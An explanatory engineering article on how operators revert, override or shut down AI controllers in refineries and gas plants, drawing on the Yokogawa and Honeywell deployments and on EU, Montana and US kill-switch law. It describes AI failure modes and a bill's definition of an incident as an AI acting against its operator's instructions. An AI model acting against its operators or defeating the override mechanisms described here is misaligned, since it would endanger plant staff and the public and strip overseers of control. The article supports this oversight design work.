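# Operator override and kill-switch design for AI controllers in process plants

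## How a process plant is controlled and where an AI controller fits

Process plants, such as refineries, chemical works and gas plants, make their products by heating, mixing, reacting and separating fluids, often without a break for months. An AI controller in such a plant is a machine-learning system whose outputs change the plant's valves or its setpoints (the target values that its control loops are meant to hold), with or without a person's approval. Operator override and kill-switch design covers how people and simpler machines take control back from it. Machine-learning systems have moved valves in working chemical plants only since about 2022, and most of what an override can achieve depends on the much older equipment around them.

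### A single loop

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Feed enters partway up, and steam heats the liquid at the base through a heat exchanger called a reboiler. Vapour rises, and the lighter component leaves at the top while the heavier one leaves at the bottom. The temperature at a well-chosen height tracks the purity of the product. In this example, the product meets its specification when that temperature is 150 °C.

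A sensor measures the temperature and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with the setpoint of 150 °C and calculates a new opening for the valve on the steam line. The valve moves, the column warms or cools, and the sensor measures the new temperature. This repeating cycle is called a control loop.

The calculation is nearly always PID, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

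$$u = u_0 + K\left(e + \frac{1}{T_i}\int e\,dt + T_d\,\frac{de}{dt}\right)$$

Here *u* is the valve opening in percent, *u₀* the opening at the start, and *e* the error, which is the setpoint minus the measured temperature. Engineers tune the other three numbers to the equipment. For example, with *K* = 2% per degree, *Tᵢ* = 10 minutes, *T_d* = 1 minute and the column at 148 °C, two degrees too cold, the proportional term immediately opens the valve by 4 percentage points. The integral term adds 0.4 points for every minute the error lasts. This removes small errors that the proportional term alone would leave. If the temperature is rising by half a degree a minute, the derivative term subtracts 1 point to keep the column from overshooting.

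An operator can run this loop in two modes. In automatic, the operator chooses the setpoint and the PID calculation moves the valve. In manual, the operator types in a valve opening, say 43%, and the valve stays there even if the temperature changes. Switching to manual therefore immediately stops a bad calculation from moving the valve, but it leaves the column without feedback until somebody checks it again.

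Many loops have a second loop inside them. If the steam pressure in the plant's supply line drops, less steam passes through the same valve opening, but the column temperature changes only minutes later. Engineers therefore add a flow meter and a flow controller to the steam line. The temperature controller sets the flow controller's setpoint (for example, 2,000 kg of steam an hour), and the flow controller moves the valve, correcting the steam flow within seconds. This arrangement is called a cascade. An operator can break it by switching the flow controller from cascade to automatic. The flow controller then stops taking setpoints from the temperature controller and holds the last one it received, or a new one the operator enters. Plants therefore had a routine way to detach a higher controller from a lower one long before AI controllers were available.

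### The layers above and around the loop

The sensors, valves, pumps and motors in a plant are called field devices. On a single site, they connect to a distributed control system (DCS), a set of industrial computers that runs hundreds or thousands of control loops and provides the control room displays. Pipelines, water networks and other spread-out installations use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), in which local controllers handle fast control tasks and a central station collects readings and sends commands over long distances.

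PID loops handle one measurement and one valve each, and the column's loops interfere with one another. More steam at the base also changes the composition at the top. More reflux, the condensed liquid that returns to the top of the column, cools the point whose temperature the steam loop controls. Model predictive control (MPC) deals with such interactions by means of a mathematical model of how every input affects every measurement over the next hour or so. At each step it searches for the series of moves that minimises a cost such as

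$$J = \sum_k (y_k - r_k)^2 + \lambda \sum_k (\Delta u_k)^2$$

where *y_k* is the predicted measurement *k* steps ahead, *r_k* its target, *Δu_k* the change in the controller's output, and *λ* a penalty on large moves. The search also respects limits, for example a maximum steam flow. MPC then carries out only the first move of the series, takes fresh measurements and solves the problem again. Its outputs are usually setpoints for PID loops, which makes it the outer controller of a large cascade. The industry files it, with some related methods, under advanced process control, or APC.

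If these controllers fail to keep the column within bounds, an alarm alerts the operator to a problem that needs a response, such as high pressure caused by a loss of cooling water at the top. The operator can cut the steam, reduce the feed or put loops in manual. The DCS may also contain interlocks, fixed rules that block or force an action under a given condition, such as stopping a pump when the vessel that feeds it runs empty.

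The safety instrumented system (SIS) backs up the operator and has its own sensors, logic and valves. When the column pressure crosses a fixed limit, the SIS shuts off the steam, whatever the DCS is commanding. Engineers call this automatic action a trip, and they design the SIS to meet a limit on how often it may fail when needed. A relief valve on the column provides a further backup. It opens without electricity or software when the pressure overcomes a spring, and vents the contents to a flare or another safe place.

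These layers work at very different speeds. Rough figures for a column of ordinary size would be:

| Layer | Time to act |
|---|---|
| PID loop in the DCS | Recalculates every 0.1 to 1 second; the valve takes a few seconds to move |
| MPC | New setpoints about once a minute; full effect over an hour or more |
| Operator answering an alarm | Minutes |
| SIS | Logic in under a second; shutoff valve closed within seconds, longer for a large one |
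| Relief valve | A fraction of a second once the pressure reaches its setting |

Process engineers draw this arrangement as nested layers of protection, each able to act when the one inside it fails. An AI controller belongs in the innermost layer, with the PID loops and MPC, so a wrong output from it should at worst cause an alarm or a trip. This assumes that the AI cannot write to the outer layers and that those layers do not rely on any value it can alter. The second condition is easier to break than it looks, as the drifting sensor example below shows.

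### Four positions for the AI

An AI can hold quite different posts within the control layer, and the post decides what an operator has to undo after removing it.

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI has no connection to the plant's valves or setpoints. It displays a recommendation, which the operator enters into the DCS or ignores. Honeywell (2026) sells its Experion Operations Assistant, launched commercially in March, as this kind of decision support. The operator can override the AI by ignoring its advice, so no override equipment is needed. But recommended setpoints that the operator has already entered stay in the DCS, where they look like any other operator entry. An operator who stops trusting the AI partway through a shift needs to know which of the current setpoints came from it.

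An AI that writes setpoints, like the one that controls cooling in Google's data centres, takes the place of the outer controller in a cascade. Suppose it has wrongly raised the column's target from 150 to 154 °C over an afternoon. If the operator then cuts the connection, the PID loop will keep working and hold the column at 154 °C. An override therefore has to stop the AI from writing setpoints and also restore a sound target.

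Where the AI moves valves directly, there may be no working control loop underneath it. The longest-running public example is a butadiene column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber ingredients. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that neither PID loops nor advanced process control could fully automate the column. Before the AI, operators set the critical valves by hand. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, they adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. If the AI is removed from such a column, the valves stay where they last were, which is right for a few minutes and then increasingly wrong as the weather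 or the feed changes. A simpler fallback controller therefore has to be ready to take over at the moment of removal.

In the fourth post, an AI agent carries out an operator's procedures by diagnosing a fault and then working through a sequence of steps across several pieces of equipment. Honeywell's Experion Cognition is the main product in this class. In Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026), Honeywell offering manager Colin Hams described how a small language model reads a plant's written procedures and turns them into automated work instructions. One agent looks for sensors that have frozen or drifted while still giving plausible readings. The system can then replace the drifted value with a calculated one in closed loop (without a person in between).

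Suppose the column's temperature sensor has drifted and reads 3 degrees low. The PID loop holds the reading at 150 °C, so the column is actually at 153 °C. The agent substitutes an estimate of 153 °C, and the loop cuts the steam until the estimate falls to 150 °C. If the agent is right, it has corrected a fault that no ordinary alarm would have caught. If it is wrong and the sensor was accurate, the column is now 3 degrees too cold while the screen shows 150 °C. Putting the loop in manual does not help much, because the false number stays on the display and any DCS alarm that uses it is also off by 3 degrees. The operator has to withdraw the substitution itself. With a longer procedure, the operator also needs to know which steps the agent has completed, because a half-finished sequence can be worse than either the starting state or the finished one, and some steps, such as feeding a reactant,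 cannot be reversed. The SIS should be unaffected because it has its own sensors, which is a strong reason to keep them separate.

Vendors' terms do not clearly distinguish these positions. "Autonomous" may describe an AI that moves two valves or a product that mostly makes suggestions. For any installation, it is more useful to know which values the software can write and what will be controlling them a minute after it stops.

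### Yokogawa's controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili

The AI on the Yokkaichi column comes from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Yokogawa developed the algorithm, called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. In outline, the algorithm handles the decision for each valve as a separate factor, which keeps the number of combinations manageable, and limits how much the control policy can change between rounds of learning.

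The trial and error takes place away from the plant. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes the usual sequence. Two years of process history go into a simulator, the agent trains against it, and engineers then install the finished model at the site. Engineers can trace an MPC controller's move to the model and limits that produced it, but they can't do this with a trained FKDPP agent, so its developers judge it largely by its behaviour in tests. Control Global reported that engineers at Yokkaichi sent the model back for more training if they found its behaviour hard to explain. The AI then spent six months only recommending settings, which operators entered if they accepted them, before it took control of the valves.

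The companies report good results from the controller. It ran the column for 35 days in January and February 2022 without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after nearly a year of control, and by 2026 it had run for more than four years. ENEOS Materials says the controller has cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control and has had no model-related problems in four years, but both claims come from an article that Yokogawa sponsored. The steam comparison is also with manual adjustment every 15 minutes, which is a weak baseline.

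Yokkaichi also has the fullest public description of an override, though it is short. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS Materials manager who presented the project, told a Yokogawa user conference that rule-based limits constrained the AI, that the existing DCS alarms and interlocks stayed active, and that operators could stop the AI and return to conventional DCS operation. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," he said. His account does not cover how many actions the return takes, what position the valves adopt, or how often anyone has practised it. These omissions matter because this column needed constant attention under conventional operation. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that after the change "the operator did not need to do anything". Operators who stop the AI must take that work back, probably at a bad moment.

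The larger installation is at Fadhili, a gas plant operated by the Saudi oil company Aramco. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling the plant's acid gas removal. Raw natural gas can contain two acid gases, carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous. A solution of amines absorbs both in one column. In a second column, heated by steam like the one described above, the solution releases them and then returns to the first. The operator needs enough steam and circulating amine to keep acid gas out of the product, but using more than that wastes money.

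Yokogawa, the vendor, reported initial results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, around 5% less power use, and far fewer manual interventions. It published these figures while a detailed evaluation was still under way, and the outcome does not seem to be public yet. Savings of this kind often come from running closer to the specification than a cautious operator would. If that is so at Fadhili, a fallback controller would take over a plant with less margin than it had before the AI was installed, and a good reversion would include restoring that margin.

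Yokogawa trained and tested the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to its CENTUM VP control system to use the plant's existing safety functions. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* makes the slightly stronger claim that the interlocks remain "fully intact", but gives no source. It also says the agents adapt to scenarios outside their training, whereas Yokogawa claims only that its AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". Neither account explains how an operator at Fadhili takes control back from the agents, or whether the agents write setpoints, valve positions or both. That is a substantial gap in the public record for a plant that handles hydrogen sulphide, though the arrangements on site may be excellent.

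### Honeywell's agents at Ruwais

Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, has tried the agent approach with Honeywell at its Ruwais complex. In January 2026, after trials in 2025, it announced a successful proof of concept in a live production environment. Indian Chemical News' *Borouge rolls out industry-first AI autonomous operations at Ruwais* (2026) lists the potential gains that the companies said the trial indicated: up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. These projections are weaker evidence than even the preliminary figures from Fadhili.

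In June Honeywell (2026) introduced the product behind the trial, Experion Cognition, with commercial release planned for the third quarter. It reported that in several pilots the software predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead. That warning could help operators a great deal, but Honeywell did not report the number of false predictions, so readers cannot tell how often the software would prompt an intervention when the plant is running normally. It also did not list the actions the software took at Ruwais without an operator's approval. Borouge plans to demonstrate the technology further and assess whether to extend it to other units.

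In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow*, Honeywell's user experience director, Graeme Laycock, explained that users can pause the system, review its next action, and allow or refuse it. Hams stressed that a plant's own experts verify every situation and response before operators can use it, so the language model does not generate new responses while the plant is running. This vetting catches bad procedures in advance. If a good procedure is applied at the wrong time, a user can still pause it, but only by noticing before the step is complete, and swapping a sensor value takes an instant. Operators would most want to know whether a pause also withdraws a substitution already made, which Laycock's description leaves unclear.

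The two vendors also run the AI in different places. Honeywell keeps Cognition separate from the control system, normally on dedicated computers a network level above the operators' stations, so the PID loops should keep running if those computers fail. Yokogawa is building AI into its control system. Its *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that AI functions would be standard in the new version, on sale from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary and so a weak source, places the AI block inside the field controller that executes the ordinary loops, where operators monitor it as they would a PID loop. If that is correct, an operator could presumably take the AI out of service by changing its mode, as on any other loop. The AI and its fallback would also share a processor,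 so a fault in that processor could disable both.

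## What "override" and "kill switch" can mean in a plant

An operator can change an AI block's mode to take the AI out of service while the column keeps running, or press the emergency shutdown button to stop the column itself. People call either control a kill switch, and they use "override" even more loosely.

The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country, and it recommended a secure "kill-switch" or other override that only authorised operators can use. A switch that shuts down the plant would cause the same harm Gartner predicted, so the advice works only if the switch removes the AI from control and leaves the plant running. Gartner probably means this kind of switch, but the recommendation doesn't specify it, so an engineer using it as a specification would have to guess.

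### Five acts

Suppose again that an AI has wrongly raised the column's temperature target from 150 to 154 °C.

An *override* replaces one AI output. For example, the operator types 150 °C over the AI's 154 °C while the AI keeps calculating. A usable override needs a hold that keeps the operator's value in place until the operator releases it. Otherwise, an AI that writes a new setpoint every minute will replace the correction within a minute. Even with a hold, the AI controls the column's other loops and may respond to the lower temperature by changing the reflux, which the operator did not ask for. Overriding one output is therefore riskier when the AI coordinates several valves than when it moves only one.

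*Reversion* transfers all of the AI's loops to conventional or manual control while the plant keeps producing. The next section describes how this is done. The return to conventional DCS operation that ENEOS Materials described at Yokkaichi is an example. To undo a reversion, operators find out why the AI misbehaved, then put it back in control starting from the current valve positions rather than the last ones it commanded.

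In a *trip*, the SIS closes the column's steam shutoff valve while the rest of the plant keeps running as far as it can. Operators then find the cause, reset the trip by hand and restart the column. A trip does not necessarily remove the AI from control. If the AI can still write to the loop, it will respond to the falling temperature in the column by opening the steam control valve. This has no effect while the shutoff valve in the same pipe is closed, but once the operator resets the trip, steam rushes in through the wide-open control valve. PID loops have a similar problem, called windup, which engineers have standard ways to fix. With an AI controller, the simplest fix is to make every trip of the column also remove the AI from control.

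An *emergency shutdown* stops a whole unit or plant. It typically cuts fuel and feed, closes valves to isolate sections from each other, and may release gas to the flare. It does not turn off emergency power, firewater pumps, the SIS or any cooling the process still needs. A person usually starts it with a button, though fire and gas detectors can also start it. The same SIS hardware often carries out both trips and emergency shutdowns, and sites differ in how they distinguish the two. In practice, an emergency shutdown affects more equipment and takes longer to recover from. A tripped pump may restart in minutes, while a whole plant may take days.

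A *bypass* disables a protective function. For example, an authorised person may suspend the high-pressure trip so that a technician can test its sensor without shutting off the steam. Everything keeps running, including the AI, but high pressure no longer causes a trip. Someone has to restore the function afterwards and check that it works. Until then, operators cannot tell from the column's behaviour that the protection is missing, which is one reason bypasses are easy to misuse (a later section covers this).

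| Act | Who or what starts it | What keeps running | How people undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Operator | The plant and the AI, minus one output | Release the held value |
| Reversion | Operator or a monitoring program | The plant, under conventional or manual control | Check the AI and put it back in control |
| Trip | SIS | The rest of the plant, and possibly the AI | Clear the cause, reset by hand, restart the equipment |
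| Emergency shutdown | Usually a person, sometimes fire or gas detectors | Emergency power, firewater, SIS, essential cooling | Inspect and restart, over hours or days |
| Bypass | Authorised person | Everything, with one protection fewer | Restore the function and test it |

The worst confusion is between an override and a bypass. Petro Solutions' *Functional Safety Glossary* explains terms from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, and lists "override" as a synonym for bypass, along with "defeat" and "inhibit". A safety engineer may therefore take an operator override to be a way to disable a trip, while somebody who writes about AI takes it to be a way for a person to correct a machine. Both will sit in the same meeting when a site installs an AI controller. If the minutes record that operators need "an override on reactor temperature",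 one of them may design a hold on the AI's setpoint while the other designs a switch that disables the high-temperature trip.

The choice among these acts also depends on how far the process has already moved from normal operation. Reversion stops the AI from making matters worse, but it does not by itself lower a pressure that has already risen. To lower it, a person or an automatic system has to move the process to a safe state.

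### A safe state depends on the hazard

According to the abstract of IEC 61511-1 (International Electrotechnical Commission, 2016), the purpose of a safety instrumented system (SIS) is to "achieve or maintain a safe state of the process". A safe state is a condition in which a given hazard cannot develop further. The definition has to name the hazard because a condition that is safe for one hazard may be dangerous for another.

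The easy case for a kill switch is a fired heater, a steel box in which burners heat oil as it flows through tubes. If the flame goes out while gas keeps flowing, the box fills with an explosive mixture. A 10-megawatt heater burns about 0.2 kg of natural gas a second, so ten seconds without a flame puts 2 kg of unburnt gas into the box, enough for about 30 cubic metres of explosive mixture at room temperature. If the oil flow fails instead, the tubes overheat and may burst, which feeds oil to the fire. Closing the fuel valves is the right response to both hazards. Engineers use valves that a spring pushes shut, so they also close if the power fails.

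But even here, a safe shutdown leaves some equipment running. The brickwork stays hot after the flame goes out, so oil should keep flowing through the tubes for a while. Before relighting, operators blow air through the box to clear any gas. A kill switch that cut the heater's fuel, oil pump and fans together would remove the main hazard but leave some avoidable ones.

An exothermic reactor is harder. Its reaction gives off heat, which a stirrer spreads through the vessel and a cooling jacket carries away. Operators often add one reactant slowly to keep the heat within what the jacket can remove. Cutting all power to such a reactor stops the feed pump, which helps. It also stops the stirrer and the cooling water pump, and the reactant already in the vessel goes on reacting. If no heat escapes, the contents reach a temperature of

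$$T_{max} = T_0 + \frac{Q}{m\,c_p}$$

where *T₀* is the temperature at the moment of the power cut, *Q* the heat that the unreacted material can still release, *m* the mass of the contents and *c_p* the heat needed to warm one kilogram by one degree. Take 5,000 kg at 80 °C with a *c_p* of 2 kJ/kg·°C. The contents need 10 megajoules for each degree. If the unreacted material can release 300 megajoules, they end at 110 °C, which the vessel may well tolerate. If it can release 1,000 megajoules, they end at 180 °C, and many mixtures start to decompose and give off gas on the way there. The climb also gets faster, because reaction rates roughly double with every 10 °C.

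In this reactor's safe state, the feed is off and the stirrer and cooling are on, both backed by emergency power. Engineers therefore choose a feed valve that closes when power fails and a cooling valve that opens. If cooling still fails, the site may need a chemical that stops the reaction or a tank of cold liquid into which operators can drain the vessel.

*Q* also depends on how the reactor has been running. At a lower temperature the reaction slows down, so more unreacted feed accumulates. An AI controller that has learned to feed a little faster, or to run a few degrees cooler, could raise *Q* from 300 to 1,000 megajoules without triggering a temperature alarm. A shutdown button that was adequate under the old operating practice would then be inadequate. Anyone who installs an AI controller on a reactor should recalculate the safe state for the full range of conditions the AI may set,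 and limit that range if the shutdown would be inadequate anywhere in it.

In other plants, making one unit safe can cause problems in the units connected to it. Suppose that at a gas plant that removes hydrogen sulphide with amines, such as Fadhili, the SIS shuts off steam to the amine column because the column's pressure is too high. The column is now safe, but raw gas keeps arriving from the wells, the outgoing pipeline cannot accept it with hydrogen sulphide in it, and the plant has almost nowhere to store it. Within minutes the operators have to cut back the wells or send raw gas to the flare, where the hydrogen sulphide burns to sulphur dioxide, which is also toxic. The unit that turns the removed hydrogen sulphide into sulphur loses its feed and may trip as well.

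Where units exchange liquids, a buffer tank gives people some time to respond. A tank with 20 cubic metres of usable contents, feeding a unit that draws 60 cubic metres an hour, runs dry in 20 minutes. An electricity network, which is Gartner's own example, allows even less time. In that example, an AI misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and disconnects whole regions, which protects the equipment but causes a blackout.

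For units like these, reversion is usually a better first response to a suspect AI than a trip, provided the process is not already close to a limit. Reversion keeps material moving, so the operators can warn the neighbouring units and then reduce the flow in an orderly way.

### Stop categories come from machinery

Much of the formal language about stopping things comes from factories. IEC 60204-1 is the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, and Europe uses it as EN 60204-1. It defines three categories of stop, which Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* sums up in a sentence each:

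- **Category 0** immediately cuts power to the actuators (the motors and other devices that move the machine), which then comes to rest uncontrolled.
- **Category 1** uses power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, and cuts the power once it has stopped.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

In a large, fully loaded centrifuge, the heavy drum may coast for many minutes after a category 0 stop. A category 1 stop uses the motor as a brake and cuts power at standstill, so it removes the danger much sooner, even though the power stays on longer.

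The standard is stricter for emergencies. According to the clause reproduced in a JVL motor manual, an emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine, and must override all other functions in every operating mode. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* page adds that category 2 is only for changing the operating mode, not for stopping in the event of danger. *How machines stop in emergency situations*, in the trade magazine Control Design, gives the same three categories from NFPA 79, the American standard for industrial machinery. It lists emergency stops only under category 1, whereas the clause in the JVL manual also allows category 0.

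These rules are based on the assumption that a machine is harmless once it stands still without power. That is true of a conveyor belt, and more or less true of the heater's burners. It is not true of the exothermic reactor, whose stirrer and cooling pump must keep running in the kind of emergency for which the standard forbids leaving the power on. A category 0 stop on the stirrer is right if a mechanic's sleeve has caught in the shaft, but wrong if the vessel is full of unreacted material. Because the stirrer's emergency stop overrides everything else, the reactor's designers have to assume that somebody will press it at a bad time, and must provide another way to control the reaction.

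Reversion does not fit any category because nothing in the plant stops, but the categories are a useful analogy for stopping the AI software. Switching off the AI's server halfway through a step resembles category 0. Letting the AI complete or undo the step and hand over its loops before it loses access resembles category 1, and would suit an agent like Honeywell's that works through long procedures. Blocking the AI from writing to the plant while it keeps calculating resembles category 2, and lets operators compare its proposals with their own actions and perhaps find the fault. As with machines, this option is a poor choice in real danger. An operator who suspects an intruder controls the AI, or doubts that the block on its commands works, should cut it off completely.

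### The "stop" button in the EU AI Act

Legislators have begun to write these actions into law, mostly without distinguishing between them. The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a kill switch. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, sets out the human oversight rules for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system "to a halt in a safe state".

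The first of these powers is an override in the sense used here, although "reverse" is too strong a word for a chemical plant, where nobody can take a reactant back out of a reaction. The stop button is more ambiguous. The clause requires the AI system to halt in a safe state, but AI software is harmless once halted, and it is the plant that needs a safe state. Read literally, the clause would allow a vendor to supply a button that stops the program and leaves each valve where it was, which would be inadequate for the Yokkaichi column. Another vendor could wire the button to an emergency shutdown. For most plants, the best reading is that the button should hand control to a working fallback controller, since Article 14 aims to minimise risks to health and safety, but the article does not mention a fallback.

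The vendor may build the oversight measures into the AI or identify measures that the deployer (here, the plant's operating company) should put in place. In process plants, the deployer will have to do much of the work on the stop button, because a vendor that sells the same controller to many sites cannot know which valves must open and which must close at each one. All these duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a company can argue for doing less.

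Article 14 may not apply to process plants at all. The relevant entry in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). Waterworks, gas networks, district heating plants and power stations may therefore be covered. Refineries and chemical works are not on the list, however dangerous they are. A plant that purifies natural gas for the public network could count as part of the gas supply, but the entry does not make this clear.

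An AI in one of the listed sectors must also be a safety component. According to *Recital 55* of the Act, safety components of critical infrastructure are systems that directly protect its physical integrity or people's health and safety. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, rewrote the general definition. A component now qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Under the amendment's seventh recital, AI meant solely for performance optimisation or automation has no safety function, and the provider determines the intended purpose. A controller that its vendor sells to save steam and amine has no safety function by that test.

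The same controller could still qualify if a fault in it can endanger people, for example by sending hydrogen sulphide into a public gas supply, whatever its vendor intended. The law firm Loyens & Loeff reads the amendment as saying roughly that features that merely optimise performance escape the high-risk class only if their failure poses no health or safety risk. Others expect a tighter boundary. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, on the Commission's draft guidelines, describes a "narrow gateway" with several conditions, all of which an AI must meet.

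None of the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page is an AI that sets valves or pumps, so they do not resolve the matter. An AI that works as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water system is in scope. A tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is out of scope, because it does not directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently. The closest example to an AI controller is a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights, which the Commission considers high-risk.

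From the operator's point of view, an independent SIS is a weak reason for a vendor not to provide a stop button, because an SIS trip and a reversion do different jobs. The gas plant above needs the reversion to avoid the trip. Vendors in the gas sector will presumably still cite the pipeline example and say that an independent SIS backs up their product. Separating the SIS from the AI controller makes the controller safer, but it also gives vendors their best argument for not providing the button.

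AI can also count as high-risk through Annex I, a list of product safety laws, if it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under one of those laws. They cover pressure equipment, so an AI that protects a pressure vessel might qualify. The 2026 amendment moved the requirements for machinery out of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

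None of this applies yet. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 14, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, mainly because the technical standards were late. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* confirms that the December 2027 date covers critical infrastructure. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, unless public authorities are to use them. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, so a vendor could keep selling a 2026 controller to private plants for years without a compliant stop button. Vendors train AI controllers separately for each site, so the exemption may depend on whether retraining the model on a new plant's data counts as a significant change, which is unclear.

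### The duty that Montana deleted

The clearest legal description of a reversion is in the original wording of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), preserved in an amendment sheet, but the passage never became law. It would have required the deployer of an AI system that controlled critical infrastructure, in whole or in part, to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". In a full shutdown, the deployer would have had to consider disruption to the infrastructure. The deployer would also have had to adopt a risk management policy, review it every year and test it. The policy had to include a fallback mechanism and a plan for continuing to operate the facility without the AI.

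The bill's phrase "human control" fits a column like the one at Yokkaichi, where people used to set the valves by hand, but in most plants the AI's loops should go back to PID controllers. "Reasonable" could mean a second or a week. Still, the bill distinguished disabling the AI from shutting down the facility and, unlike Article 14, treated the fallback as part of the duty.

The bill's sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, requested the amendment that removed all this. As enacted, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only that the deployer develop a reasonable risk management policy *after* deploying the system, and consider a recognised framework in doing so, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough, and there is no longer a duty to test. A company could comply with a document that describes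 no way to remove the AI.

The amendment also narrowed the duty to "critical" AI, meaning AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. The act does not define a consequential decision, so it is hard to tell whether a new steam setpoint is one. The retreat is less surprising because the act's main purpose is to restrict government limits on private computing. The original bill did, however, list the ability to shut down an AI-controlled facility and return it to human control among the interests that could justify such limits, and the enacted version replaced that item with the risk management policy.

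### A kill switch at the developer's end

In the US Congress, "kill switch" has taken on a meaning that doesn't concern plants. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July as H.R. 9917. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill's target as the developers of the most powerful AI systems. The text Lieu posted covers a system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing, the company offers it to others through an online service or similar channel, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An AI controller that a vendor trains on a simulator of one column is far below these thresholds.

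Such a company would have to be able to stop its model from producing outputs, end or suspend users' access, and shut the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a serious incident. Under the bill, such an incident can be a system pursuing an unintended goal, for example by acting against its operator's instructions in critical infrastructure. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

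A refinery operator would not control this switch. If the refinery used an agent that ran on one of the covered models, an order to the developer would remove the agent from the plant at a time nobody on site had chosen. The developer would have to notify users "to the extent practicable", but only after receiving the order, and an appeal would not suspend the order. The plant would be forced to revert to a fallback controller if one were ready, and would lose control if not (a later section covers plants that lose an AI service they depend on).

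The drafters seem to have recognized the problem. When the department writes the rules, it must consider a graduated set of measures, including moving an AI-dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. It must also consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill itself does not require anyone to have a backup.

Some milder measures could also be worse for a plant than a full stop, after which operators would at least know that the AI was off. Throttling, for example, slows the model's outputs. If an AI that wrote a setpoint every minute now writes one every ten, the loop appears to work but acts on old information, and the process may begin to swing. Falling back to an earlier version puts a controller in charge that nobody has tested on that plant in its present state.

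Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected as chair of their caucus, wants it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

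## Returning control from the AI with one action

A reversion, unlike a developer's kill switch, starts from a control on the operators' own screens.

Suppose an AI moves the steam valve of the distillation column directly. It is holding the valve at 62%, and the column is at 148 °C, two degrees below its setpoint. A PID controller stands by as the fallback. An operator who distrusts the AI presses a button marked "AI off", and a well-designed reversion runs as follows:

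1. The button sends a command to the DCS. It sits on the display the operator already has open for the column, and it needs no password.
2. The DCS changes the loop's mode from one in which the valve follows an outside value to automatic.
3. From then on, the DCS rejects anything the AI writes to the valve.
4. The PID controller takes over from the valve's present position of 62%.
5. The display shows the loop's new mode, the valve position and the setpoint now in force. It reads the mode back from the loop itself, because a light that only confirmed the button press would also come on if the switch had failed.

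The DCS can do all this in a second or two, but the operator may take much longer to decide to use the switch. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the Yokkaichi team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35-day trial to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A fast switch helps very little if operators believe they need permission, so a site should state in writing that they may use it at any time without giving a reason.

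### Why the switch belongs in the DCS

An "AI off" button can send a stop request to the AI's software, or it can make the DCS stop accepting the software's output. A request works only if the software is running properly, the network delivers the request and no intruder has tampered with either. An operator who suspects that something is wrong with the AI can't assume any of this. Blocking the output at the DCS works even if the AI's server has crashed or the software keeps sending valve positions, because the DCS no longer uses them to move the valve.

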